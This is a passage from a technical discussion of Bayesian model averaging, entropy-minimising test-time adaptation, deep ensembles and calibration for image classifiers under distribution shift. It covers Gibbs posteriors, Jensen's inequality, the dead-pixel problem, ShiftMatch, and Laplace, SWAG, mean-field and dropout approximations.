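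The formula also divides the total entropy by $m$. A thousand foggy pictures therefore carry no more weight than ten, though they give a better estimate of the mean. The weight comes from $\alpha$, which Zhou and Levine set to 10,000 for the CIFAR pictures and to about 3,300 for ImageNet, where they tuned it on four kinds of corruption outside the test set. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, lowering the mean entropy by 0.01 multiplies the posterior density by $e^{100}$. An effect that large is hard to interpret as a prior belief about how ambiguous pictures are.

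### Could the entropy term be a real likelihood?

Corrales and Ríos Insua don't require a likelihood. They multiply the prior by $\exp(-\beta\ell)$, where $\ell$ is a loss such as the entropy and $\beta$ is its weight, and call the result a Gibbs posterior. They state that the exponentiated loss scores each parameter setting and is generally not a model of how the data arose. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which $\ell$ is a negative log marginal likelihood and $\beta=1$.

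Ganev and Aitchison do find a likelihood, by modelling how people build image collections. Suppose $S$ annotators label each picture independently, and the picture enters the collection only if they all agree. The probability that it gets in is

$$P(\text{consensus}\mid x,\theta)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)^S .$$

With two annotators, a 90/10 picture gets into the collection with probability 0.82 and a 50/50 picture with probability 0.5. A picture's presence in the collection is therefore evidence for parameter settings that classify it confidently. With $S$ annotators, the log probability that a picture gets in is at least $-(S-1)H(Y\mid x,\theta)$, so minimising entropy raises a lower bound on a true log-likelihood. On data simulated from this model, Ganev and Aitchison sampled networks from the posterior and found that more unlabelled points improved the test log-likelihood whenever $S$ was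 above 1. With $S=1$, every point gets in, so the model reduces to the standard one, and the unlabelled points gave no benefit.

Ganev and Aitchison also tested the idea on photographs of galaxies, each labelled by about 50 volunteers, using a related loss. When they kept only the 8.2% of pictures on which the volunteers agreed most, adding unlabelled pictures improved accuracy. On unfiltered pictures, adding large numbers of unlabelled examples made both accuracy and log-likelihood much worse. Pictures from a roadside camera would not be filtered for agreement. Those in ImageNet-C were, before they were corrupted, so the standard benchmarks may well overstate how well the entropy prior works. Ganev and Aitchison acknowledge that classes can be well separated without filtering, in which case entropy minimisation could also work on raw data.

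### Why the MAP estimate becomes more confident

Suppose one accepts the posterior and predicts with its highest point, $\theta^*$. Let $\theta_0$ be the setting that maximises $q$, which is where adaptation starts, and let $\bar H(\theta)$ be the mean entropy on the new pictures. Since $\theta^*$ has the higher posterior density and $\theta_0$ the higher $q$,

$$\alpha\bar H(\theta^*)\;\le\;\alpha\bar H(\theta_0)+\log q(\theta^*)-\log q(\theta_0)\;\le\;\alpha\bar H(\theta_0).$$

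The MAP estimate therefore never has a higher mean entropy than the unadapted network, and the proof does not depend on whether its answers are right. Zhou and Levine conclude that any single model from this posterior will probably be overconfident. The inequality proves only that confidence goes up. The model becomes overconfident if accuracy does not keep pace, but accuracy sometimes did keep pace in the short runs that Amin and Kim measured.

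A correct Bayesian model can have an overconfident best setting because its prior encodes the belief that each picture has one clear label, but not that anyone knows which one. Two settings that label a foggy shape with 98% confidence, one as a truck and the other as a car, are both consistent with this prior. If both also fit the training data, both keep substantial posterior weight. The uncertainty about the label is in their disagreement, so choosing one setting discards it.

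### How many settings fit the same pictures

This explanation requires that unlabelled pictures leave several different solutions open. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* with DeYO, a method that minimises entropy only on pictures that pass a filter. They ran it five times on pictures with severe zoom blur, one picture at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost equal, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing a run by its entropy would not have found the most accurate one.

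Zoom blur is an extreme case, though. On the same vision transformer, the standard deviation of DeYO's accuracy across seeds was 4.8 points for zoom blur but at most 0.3 points for eleven of the other fourteen corruptions. On a ResNet-50, the standard deviation was 6.1 points for fog, 4.3 for zoom blur and below one point for every other corruption. Runs with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, but for most corruptions these results don't show that they did.

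The same thing happens in semi-supervised learning with a different loss. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled pictures. Their loss penalised a network for changing its prediction when they shifted, flipped or otherwise altered a picture. Training kept moving between solutions, many of them about equally accurate. Between epochs 170 and 180 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures), the predicted class changed on 7.1% of test pictures for one method with this kind of loss and 6.1% for another, compared with 3.9% for a network trained on labels alone.

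However, Athiwaratkun and colleagues recommend averaging the networks' weights, whereas Bayesian model averaging averages their predictions. They tried both on pairs of networks from the same training run. Averaging the two networks' predictions cut the error by 0.9 percentage points relative to the pair's mean error, and averaging their weights into a single network cut it by 1.2 points. They chose weight averaging because the gain was at least as large and prediction takes no more compute than with one network. Their final method reached 5.0% error with 4,000 labels, compared with a previous best of 6.3%.

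A weight-averaged network is a point estimate. It may be more accurate than the networks it came from, but its predictions can't show that theirs differed, and the inequalities below do not apply to it. The paper provides good evidence that many solutions are consistent with unlabelled data, but little evidence on whether averaging predictions improves confidence, because it compared only error rates.

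### Three confident networks

Suppose three adapted networks classify a picture as A (truck) or B (car), and each gives its favoured class 0.98. Two favour A and one favours B. With equal weights, the average gives A a probability of $(0.98+0.98+0.02)/3=0.66$. The NLL depends on the true class:

| True class | Mean NLL of the three | NLL of the average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
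| B | 2.61 | 1.08 | 1.54 |

The average beats the networks' mean score whichever class is true. When A is true, the average does much worse than either network that favours A, since each of those has an NLL of only 0.02, but we wouldn't average if we knew which networks were right. A single network that always gives A a probability of 0.98 in cases like this would have a better NLL than the average only if A were the true class more than about 88% of the time.

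### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

The result in the table is general. Let settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ have weights $w_k$ that are non-negative and sum to one, write $p_k(c)$ for the probability that setting $k$ gives class $c$, and let $\bar p(c)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(c)$. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The function $-\log$ is convex, so for the true class $y$

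$$-\log\bar p(y)\;\le\;\sum_k w_k\bigl(-\log p_k(y)\bigr).$$

This holds for every picture, and so for the NLL over any set of pictures. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves it for equal weights, using the fact that an arithmetic mean is at least as large as a geometric mean. The same inequality holds for the Brier score because it is also convex.

The exact size of the gain, which *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) derives for arbitrary weights, is

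$$\sum_k w_k\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_k(y)} .$$

The gain from averaging is zero only if all the parameter settings give the true class the same probability. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) proves that, for any distribution over parameters, the gain is at least a weighted variance of the probabilities that the settings assign to the true class.

Neither the proof nor the formula uses Bayes' rule, so the weights could be random instead of coming from a posterior. The inequality holds even if all the networks are bad. It also compares the average only with the mean score of its own members, which is the expected score of a member picked at random, and not with the best member or a different, recalibrated network.

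More disagreement is not necessarily better, either. In the table, the gain from averaging is larger when B is true, because two networks are then badly wrong instead of one, but the average's NLL is worse (1.08 against 0.42). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) argues more generally, for a related decomposition of ensemble loss, that greater diversity is guaranteed to help only if the members' bias and variance stay fixed, and that measures that increase diversity often change those too.

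Confidence obeys a similar inequality. For every class $c$, $p_k(c)$ is at most member $k$'s top probability, so

$$\max_c\bar p(c)\;\le\;\sum_k w_k\max_c p_k(c).$$

Averaging can't raise confidence above the members' mean confidence. In the example, it lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.66. The two confidences are equal whenever all members share a top choice. If all three networks had given A 0.98, the average would also have been 0.98, even if the picture showed a car. Averaging therefore corrects overconfidence only where the networks give different answers.

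This selectivity is also the best argument for averaging several networks rather than softening a single network's predictions. Dividing all logits by a constant above 1 lowers confidence on every picture, including easy ones. An average of several networks stays confident where they agree, which is far more useful if they disagree mostly on the pictures they get wrong.

This guarantee does not extend to accuracy or ECE. With two classes, if three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, two of them are right, but their average gives it 0.38 and is wrong. Averaging can also worsen ECE if the networks are already underconfident.

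### Where the average's uncertainty comes from

The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k H(p_k)}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{r(c)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ measures how far a distribution $p$ is from $r$, and is zero only when they are equal. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) measures disagreement between ensemble members by their mean divergence from their average. This mean divergence equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which parameter setting is right. In ordinary Bayesian classification, the expected entropy is the aleatoric part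 of the uncertainty and the mutual information is the epistemic part.

For the three networks, the average has an entropy of 0.64. Only 0.10 of that is expected entropy, and the other 0.54 is mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. Entropy minimisation makes a split like this likely, because the loss in Zhou and Levine's posterior applies to each parameter setting's own predictions and so lowers the expected entropy. Any uncertainty left after a long adaptation has to come from the mutual information. Minimising the entropy of the average instead would also penalise disagreement, and so remove the uncertainty that averaging was meant to preserve.

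The split also loses its usual meaning. When thick fog hides the difference between a truck and a car, all of the uncertainty should be expected entropy. But after adaptation, half of the parameter settings might give "truck" a probability of 0.98 and the other half might give "car" 0.98. The average is still 50/50, which is correct, but nearly all of its entropy now appears as uncertainty about the parameters, which wrongly suggests that more labels could resolve it. If adaptation pushes every setting towards "truck", the average is wrong as well.

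### When the Bayesian average is optimal

Jensen's inequality only ranks the average against its members. The Bayesian guarantee is much stronger, and needs much stronger conditions. Suppose that $\theta$ really comes from the prior $p(\theta)$ and that the labels really come from $p(y\mid x,\theta)$. Then, given the training set and a new picture, the label's distribution is exactly the posterior-weighted average $p(y\mid x,D)$. For any other forecast $r(y\mid x,D)$ based on the same information,

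$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log r(y\mid x,D)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x,D)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid x,D)\bigr)\bigr]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Under these conditions, no forecast has a lower expected NLL or Brier score than the posterior average, including forecasts from the MAP estimate or a recalibrated network. The average is also perfectly calibrated, and choosing its top class maximises expected accuracy. If the equal weights in the three-network example were the true posterior weights, predicting with one of the networks that favour A instead of the average would raise expected NLL by 0.70.

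The expectation is taken over parameters, training sets, pictures and labels, all of which must follow the model. The argument therefore concerns average performance over the problems that the prior describes. In a single problem with a fixed true $\theta$, a point estimate can outperform averaging over parameters.

For adaptation without labels, "prior" includes the entropy term. The optimality result holds for the ideal version of Zhou and Levine's model if label entropy in fog follows $\exp(-\alpha H)$ with the right $\alpha$, and if one integrates over the whole posterior. In practice, Zhou and Levine estimate the input distributions from the pictures and choose $\alpha$ by tuning. They then adapt each network in a deep ensemble to its own MAP estimate and average the results with equal weights. The Jensen inequalities still apply to that average, but the optimality result doesn't. It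 doesn't apply to a Gibbs posterior built on an arbitrary loss either, because the exponentiated loss need not correspond to any probability.

Seeger says that Bayesian prediction is a valid strategy even when the model is wrong, and that it often outperforms other methods on tasks where one can encode real prior knowledge. This judgement comes from experience, and no theorem supports it for a classifier whose inputs have shifted.

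## Why averaging can mislead when the inputs shift

The usual priors for neural networks encode very little real knowledge, and on corrupted pictures this can make the Bayesian average much worse than a single network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with a 20-layer network, the average classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10-C pictures correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate. On clean pictures, the average was more than five points ahead.

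A crude approximation of the posterior can't be the cause, because the average came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method whose draws follow the posterior exactly if it runs for long enough. The posterior came from clean, labelled pictures and stayed the same when the corrupted ones arrived, so no network adapted in these experiments.

### A pixel that is always black

In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (value zero) in every picture. Let $w$ be the weight that connects one of these pixels to a neuron in the network's first layer. The network multiplies $w$ by zero on every training picture, so $w$ has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the remaining parameters $\theta_{-w}$, the posterior splits:

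$$p(\theta\mid D)=p(\theta_{-w}\mid D)\,p(w).$$

The posterior for $w$ is therefore still the prior, usually a Gaussian centred on zero, and each posterior draw gives $w$ a random value. The MAP estimate sets $w$ to zero, the peak of that Gaussian.

This makes no difference until the corners stop being black. Suppose 100 border pixels are black throughout training, the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, and noise then gives those pixels values with a standard deviation of 3 (Izmailov and colleagues used both standard deviations on MNIST). Take a neuron that receives a total input of 1 from the rest of the picture. Under the MAP estimate it still receives 1. In a posterior draw, the border adds a random amount with standard deviation $0.1\times\sqrt{100}\times 3=3$, which makes the total negative in about 37% of draws. The usual activation function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves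 positive ones unchanged, so averaging over draws doesn't cancel the noise, and the neuron's mean output rises from 1 to about 1.76.

This is compatible with Jensen's inequality, which compares the average only with its own members. Almost every member here has random border weights, so the MAP estimate, which sets them all to zero, is nothing like a typical draw. The optimality guarantee also still holds, because it assumes that the true parameters come from the prior. Under this prior, border pixels do affect the label, but the training pictures happen not to show how.

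The problem with dead pixels also arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set. The matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP estimate sets it to zero. In convolutional networks, the same holds for weighted sums within small patches of the image. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise to MNIST along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise hurt the average but barely affected the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

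### Accuracy with near-exact sampling

HMC needs so much compute that most of the experiments use small networks. Mean-field variational inference is an approximation that needs less compute and gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. The table shows accuracy (%) for a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
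| MAP estimate | 98.5 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field | 97.9 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

With a convolutional network and a different prior, HMC fell to the level of random guessing on fog and brightness, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

Bayesian averaging can also give unreliable uncertainty estimates when the inputs shift. On CIFAR-10-C, its log-likelihood and ECE were better than the MAP estimate's on average, but much worse than the ensemble's under heavy corruption. Under the most severe impulse noise and pixelation, it did worse than the MAP estimate on both measures. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested regression networks on inputs from a region with no training data, and found that HMC became overconfident there, although it predicted more accurately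 than any mean-field network.

HMC can still beat the MAP estimate when the inputs shift. In one test, ten pixels revealed the class in training but were missing at test time. A convolutional network scored 64% with HMC, 49% with the MAP estimate and 73% as an ensemble.

### Why cruder approximations suffer less

Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP estimate, which already shrinks the unconstrained weights, so the ensemble average is safe too. For the mean-field approximation, suppose two pixels are equal in every training picture. Only the sum of their weights affects the training predictions, so the data don't constrain the difference. But the approximation uses independent Gaussians, which give the sum and the difference the same variance, so when the data constrain the sum, the difference becomes narrow too. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could represent the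 unconstrained direction, and Izmailov and colleagues show that it would inherit the problem. If a pixel is truly dead, the unconstrained direction is a single weight, and the mean-field approximation fails in the same way as HMC.

So some methods work well on shifted inputs partly because they represent the posterior less faithfully. An ensemble's good result on shifted data is evidence for averaging several trained networks, but it is little evidence about whether the exact posterior average would perform well.

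The benefit of averaging trained networks extends beyond artificial corruptions. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximations, excluding HMC, on recordings of sleeping rodents. They trained on ordinary mice and tested on animals from other laboratories, mice with narcolepsy, and rats. Ensembles of ten lowered the average Brier score under shift from 0.242 to 0.162 for one type of network and from 0.215 to 0.187 for another. Rescaling a single network's logits lowered it only to 0.239 and 0.210. No network adapted here either, and the test groups were small.

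### What unlabelled pictures can repair

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that uses the training pictures but not their labels. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training pictures, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Directions that never vary in training now have a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised HMC's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%. It did little for fog and brightness, which shift the mean of the whole picture, and for those a second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero, helped a lot. On CIFAR-10-C the covariance prior made HMC competitive with ensembles, though it still lost to the MAP estimate on reduced contrast.

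Neither prior uses the corrupted pictures, although an adapting classifier has them. An entropy term would let these pictures change the posterior, but it might make things worse. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, making one formerly black pixel bright enough can cause a posterior draw to predict the same class whatever the rest of the picture shows. The draw's logits grow with the pixel's brightness, so its confidence approaches 1 and its entropy 0. The entropy term would then favour this useless parameter setting over one that ignores the pixel and gives slightly uncertain predictions.

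Correcting the network's activations works much better. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, developed a method called ShiftMatch, which transforms the activations at every layer before the next weights act on them:

$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+M_{\text{train}} .$$

Here $\tilde H_{\text{test}}$ holds the activations on the new pictures minus their mean, the matrices $C$ are covariances, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. The factor $C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}$ removes the correlations found in the corrupted pictures, and $C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}$ restores those of the training set. If a direction had no variance in training, $C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}$ maps it to zero, so noise in a dead pixel never reaches the random weights.

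ShiftMatch's transformation changes nothing on training images, so the posterior stays the same. This let Wang and Aitchison reuse existing HMC draws for the 20-layer network, each of which took about an hour on 512 of Google's AI chips. At the highest corruption severity on CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch raised accuracy by 24.6 points for HMC, 12.4 for an ensemble of 50 networks and 13.1 for a single network. Matching only means and variances, much as batch-normalisation methods do, already raised HMC's accuracy by 21.9 points.

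This is a strong reply to the dead-pixel objection, but a limited argument for Bayesian averaging. HMC had been worse than the ensemble at every severity, and with ShiftMatch the two performed about equally, so HMC used far more compute for no clear advantage. Ordinary ensembles still had the best ECE, though Wang and Aitchison warn that ECE is hard to compare between classifiers of such different accuracy. ShiftMatch also works best when the pictures in a batch share a corruption, and it helped less on batches that were half clean. For ImageNet it estimated the new covariances from 1,000 pictures, several times the usual batch size in online adaptation.

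ShiftMatch uses the unlabelled images to change the activations but not the distribution over parameters. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes changing this distribution, using a prior that depends on both the training and test inputs, so that the posterior can account for worse predictions on unfamiliar data.

### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Averaging can also lower confidence too far. Suppose cars and trucks are equally common, and two signals each identify the vehicle correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors given the true class. One might be the vehicle's outline and the other its engine noise. If both indicate a truck, the probability of a truck is

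$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=0.94,$$

but the average of the two forecasts is 0.80. If they disagree, the correct probability is 0.5 and the average gives exactly that. The signals agree 68% of the time, which leads to these scores:

| Forecast | ECE | NLL | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either signal alone | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| Correct combination | 0 | 0.374 | 0.235 |

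The average has a better NLL and Brier score than the separate signals, as Jensen's inequality implies. But it is miscalibrated even though both of the forecasts it combines are perfectly calibrated, and it achieves only slightly more than half of the possible gain in NLL.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that when each forecaster correctly uses its own information and the forecasts differ, no weighted average with positive weights is the correct combination. Ideally, one would pool the underlying information, but this is rarely possible when only the forecasts are available. The paper also shows that averaging tends to spread forecasts out, which helps explain why it does well with overconfident forecasters.

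The example is less damaging to Bayesian averaging than it looks, because the signals are separate pieces of evidence, whereas the parameter settings in a posterior are rival hypotheses about one rule. If exactly one of two settings is right and both give "truck" a probability of 0.80, the probability of a truck is 0.80, and their agreement doesn't raise it. A deep ensemble is probably between these two cases. Its members train on the same pictures but may rely on different features, in which case their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

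Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that the effect occurs in real ensembles. Averaging never raises mean confidence, so if every member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the members' mean accuracy. Ensembles are usually built to be more accurate than their members, and if this one is, it must be underconfident overall. On CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales calibrated the members of ensembles for three kinds of network, and the ensemble was underconfident each time.

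Their remedy is to average first and calibrate afterwards. Dividing the ensemble's logits by one fitted constant cut the ECE from 11.6% to 2.2% for a small network and from 3.2% to 1.8% for a larger one, and left a third at about 1.6%. Forecasters in other fields use similar corrections. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes one that passes the averaged probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. When both parameters are 3, this function leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.80 into 0.942, which is almost exactly the correct probability in the two-signal example. Even so, plain averaging remains the main method in most applications, according to work cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

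All these corrections need labels. Wu and Gales held back 5,000 labelled pictures to fit theirs, but a roadside camera has no labelled pictures of fog. A correction fitted in clear weather will work in fog only if the ensemble's confidence is related to its accuracy in the same way in both conditions. Entropy minimisation tends to make the members overconfident, so averaging at least moves confidence in the right direction by lowering it, but it may lower it too much or too little. Sørensen and colleagues found that averaging often reduced severe overconfidence under shift, but that some of the methods then became underconfident.

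### What justifies an exponentiated loss

Corrales and Ríos Insua defend the entropy term with generalised Bayesian inference, which updates a prior with a loss where no likelihood is available. Their Gibbs posterior, $q^*(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\exp(-\beta\ell(\theta))$, is the solution to a reasonable problem:

$$q^*=\arg\min_q\;\Bigl\{\beta\,\mathbb E_q[\ell(\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}.$$

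This holds because the bracket equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$ plus a constant. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the best compromise between low expected loss and closeness to the prior. It is also consistent over time, because updating on one loss and then on another gives the same result as updating once on their sum.

This defence needs a loss that measures what the user cares about, even though it doesn't require a true model of the pictures. Someone who runs a roadside camera wants correct labels, and low entropy is only a stand-in for those.

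Entropy is a poor substitute for NLL on pictures in thick fog, where the label is ambiguous. Suppose setting A correctly gives "truck" a probability of 0.5 for such pictures, while setting B gives it 0.98. Their entropies are 0.693 and 0.098. With $\beta=1$, each foggy batch multiplies the odds in favour of B by $e^{0.595}\approx1.8$, or about 150,000-fold after 20 batches. Yet B's expected NLL on these pictures is 1.97, compared with 0.69 for A. Unless the method lets old evidence fade, more of these pictures will further concentrate the posterior on the wrong setting.

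This is the standard worry about misspecified models, in which no parameter setting describes the data well but the posterior concentrates anyway. Izmailov and colleagues distinguish this from their own problem, in which a dead pixel does harm because the posterior fails to concentrate. When a misspecified model is trained with labels, the posterior at least tends towards the settings with the best expected log-likelihood. With an entropy loss, which uses no labels, it tends towards the settings that give the most confident predictions.

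Averaging B with an equally confident setting C that favours "car" offers some protection, but only if B and C start out equally probable, because each foggy batch supports both equally. If training left B three times as probable as C, the average gives "truck" a probability of 0.74, and further foggy batches won't correct it.

Averaging doesn't seem to detect ambiguity any better than a single network, either. Some of the recordings Sørensen and colleagues used had labels from two human scorers, who sometimes disagreed. The entropy of the MAP network's prediction identified these disputed cases moderately well, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a disputed case above an undisputed one) of about 0.76. The averages scored between 0.71 and 0.77. This fits the theory, because inherent ambiguity should appear in each parameter setting's own predictions.

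Pictures that belong to none of the classifier's classes are a harder case. If a deer walks in front of a camera whose classifier knows only cars and trucks, no available answer is right, but the entropy term still favours parameter settings that choose one confidently. Without that term, averaging can help to flag such pictures. Wang and Aitchison tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with pictures from other collections, using low confidence to flag them. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.85 with HMC and 0.83 with an ensemble, and for photographs of house numbers it was 0.87 and 0.79. So the HMC posterior, which did worst on corrupted pictures, was better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar ones. None of these networks had undergone entropy minimisation, which could make the settings confident about the deer. If they also agreed on an answer, their average would be confident too, and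 low confidence would no longer flag the picture.

Corrales and Ríos Insua suggest giving uncertain pictures less influence. With $C$ classes, picture $i$ gets the weight

$$\beta_i=\beta\left(1-\frac{H_i}{\log C}\right).$$

With two classes, an image with predicted probabilities of 50/50 then has zero weight, and one at 60/40 has a weight of 3% of $\beta$. This reduces the influence of images for which the network's prediction is uncertain, but a deer misclassified as a truck with 98% confidence still has a weight of 86% of $\beta$.

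### Why theory doesn't fix the weight

The formula does not determine $\beta$. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the log-likelihood has a fixed scale, and doubling it would count every label twice. The scale of an arbitrary loss is not fixed in this way. For example, measuring entropy in bits instead of natural units multiplies it by 1.44, which changes the posterior unless $\beta$ changes to compensate.

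We can't use the unlabelled pictures to choose $\beta$ by maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over the prior), which is a common way to choose such constants. The equivalent here is $\int p(\theta)\exp(-\beta\ell(\theta))\,d\theta$. Since entropy is never negative, this integral is largest at $\beta=0$, which means ignoring the new pictures altogether.

Batch size also matters, because Corrales and Ríos Insua define the loss as a mean over the batch. With a constant $\beta$, 200 pictures that arrive as two batches of 100 carry twice the weight of the same pictures in a single batch. Making $\beta$ proportional to the batch size would remove this inconsistency, but we would still have to choose the constant of proportionality. Corrales and Ríos Insua treat it as a hyperparameter. If we have no labelled pictures from a similar shift to tune it on, the posterior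 may be far too narrow or too wide, and we could not detect this from the unlabelled stream.

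## How the average is approximated in practice

Even with $\beta$ fixed, the average is too hard to compute. The integral has no closed form, and with millions of parameters it has far too many dimensions for a grid. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for a camera that must label each batch immediately.

Practical methods make two approximations. They replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, then approximate the average class probabilities under $q$. These choices are largely separate, even when a single name refers to both. For example, a method can fit an elaborate $q$ and still predict using only its mean, which is a point estimate.

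### One Gaussian around one solution

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Let $\mathcal L(\theta)$ be the training loss including weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Up to a constant, $\mathcal L$ is the negative log posterior. Its gradient is zero at the MAP estimate $\theta^*$, so nearby

$$\mathcal L(\theta)\approx\mathcal L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \Lambda=\nabla^2\mathcal L(\theta^*).$$

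Exponentiating $-\mathcal L$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. The curvature $\Lambda$ is the sum of a contribution from the labels and one from the prior. If the labels contribute 99 for some weight and the prior contributes 1, that weight's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The labels contribute nothing for a dead pixel's weight, so its standard deviation is 1, the same as under the prior. A Laplace approximation that covers the first layer therefore also has the dead-pixel problem.

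Computing $\Lambda$ takes one pass over the labelled pictures after training, and the training set can then be deleted. Corrales and Ríos Insua suggest this Gaussian as a starting distribution for online adaptation.

$\Lambda$ is hard to use in full because it has an entry for every pair of weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the approximations. The crudest keeps only the diagonal. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from one matrix for its inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full matrix has about 69 billion entries, KFAC about 524,000 and the diagonal about 262,000. On pictures of clothing, a small network had an NLL of 0.302 with the diagonal, 0.282 with KFAC and 0.285 with the full matrix, but predictions with the full matrix took twice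 as long.

The prior's variance, which controls how wide the Gaussian is, must also be chosen. One can tune it on held-out labels or maximise the marginal likelihood. Maximising the marginal likelihood fails for an entropy loss but works here because the training pictures have labels. Both methods set the width using pictures taken in clear weather.

SWAG, from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, estimates the Gaussian from the path that training takes. After normal training, gradient descent continues at a high, constant step size, so the weights keep moving around the solution instead of settling. Once per epoch, SWAG updates a running average of each weight and of its square. In the diagonal version, SWAG-Diagonal, each weight then gets

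$$\mu=\overline{\theta},\qquad \sigma^2=\overline{\theta^2}-\overline{\theta}^{\,2}.$$

Full SWAG also keeps the last few deviations of the weights from their mean, to capture how the weights vary together. Each network drawn from the Gaussian needs fresh batch-normalisation statistics, because the stored ones were computed with different weights. A TENT-style classifier already recomputes these statistics for every batch.

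Maddox and colleagues found that the posterior density near the solution is close to Gaussian along the directions training explores. They also show that deep networks violate the assumptions of an earlier theory that treated the path of training as a sample from the posterior. The width of the Gaussian that SWAG fits therefore depends partly on the step size. Weight decay holds a dead pixel's weight near zero throughout this phase, so SWAG gives it almost no variance. This describes the posterior incorrectly, but it is useful when noise reaches that pixel.

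### Mean-field inference and dropout

Mean-field variational inference learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight during training, by maximising

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term favors distributions whose draws explain the labels, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. At each step, the method draws a random number $\varepsilon$ for every weight from a standard Gaussian, sets $\theta=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, and follows the gradient with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Some variants use natural-gradient steps, which can also run online. Storing both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every weight doubles the number of parameters, and the method requires a new training run. Maddox and colleagues note that this training is difficult for large architectures such as deep residual networks.

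Users often adjust the objective as well. Daxberger and colleagues, following earlier work, multiplied the KL term by 0.1 in their comparison of methods. This has the same effect as counting every label ten times, so the fitted distribution is narrower than the stated prior and likelihood would give.

Monte Carlo dropout needs the least preparation because many networks already train with dropout. Leaving it on at prediction time and averaging ten or more runs approximates an average over networks and requires no extra storage. But practitioners usually choose the dropout rate in advance, so how much the runs disagree partly reflects that choice.

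### Several separate solutions

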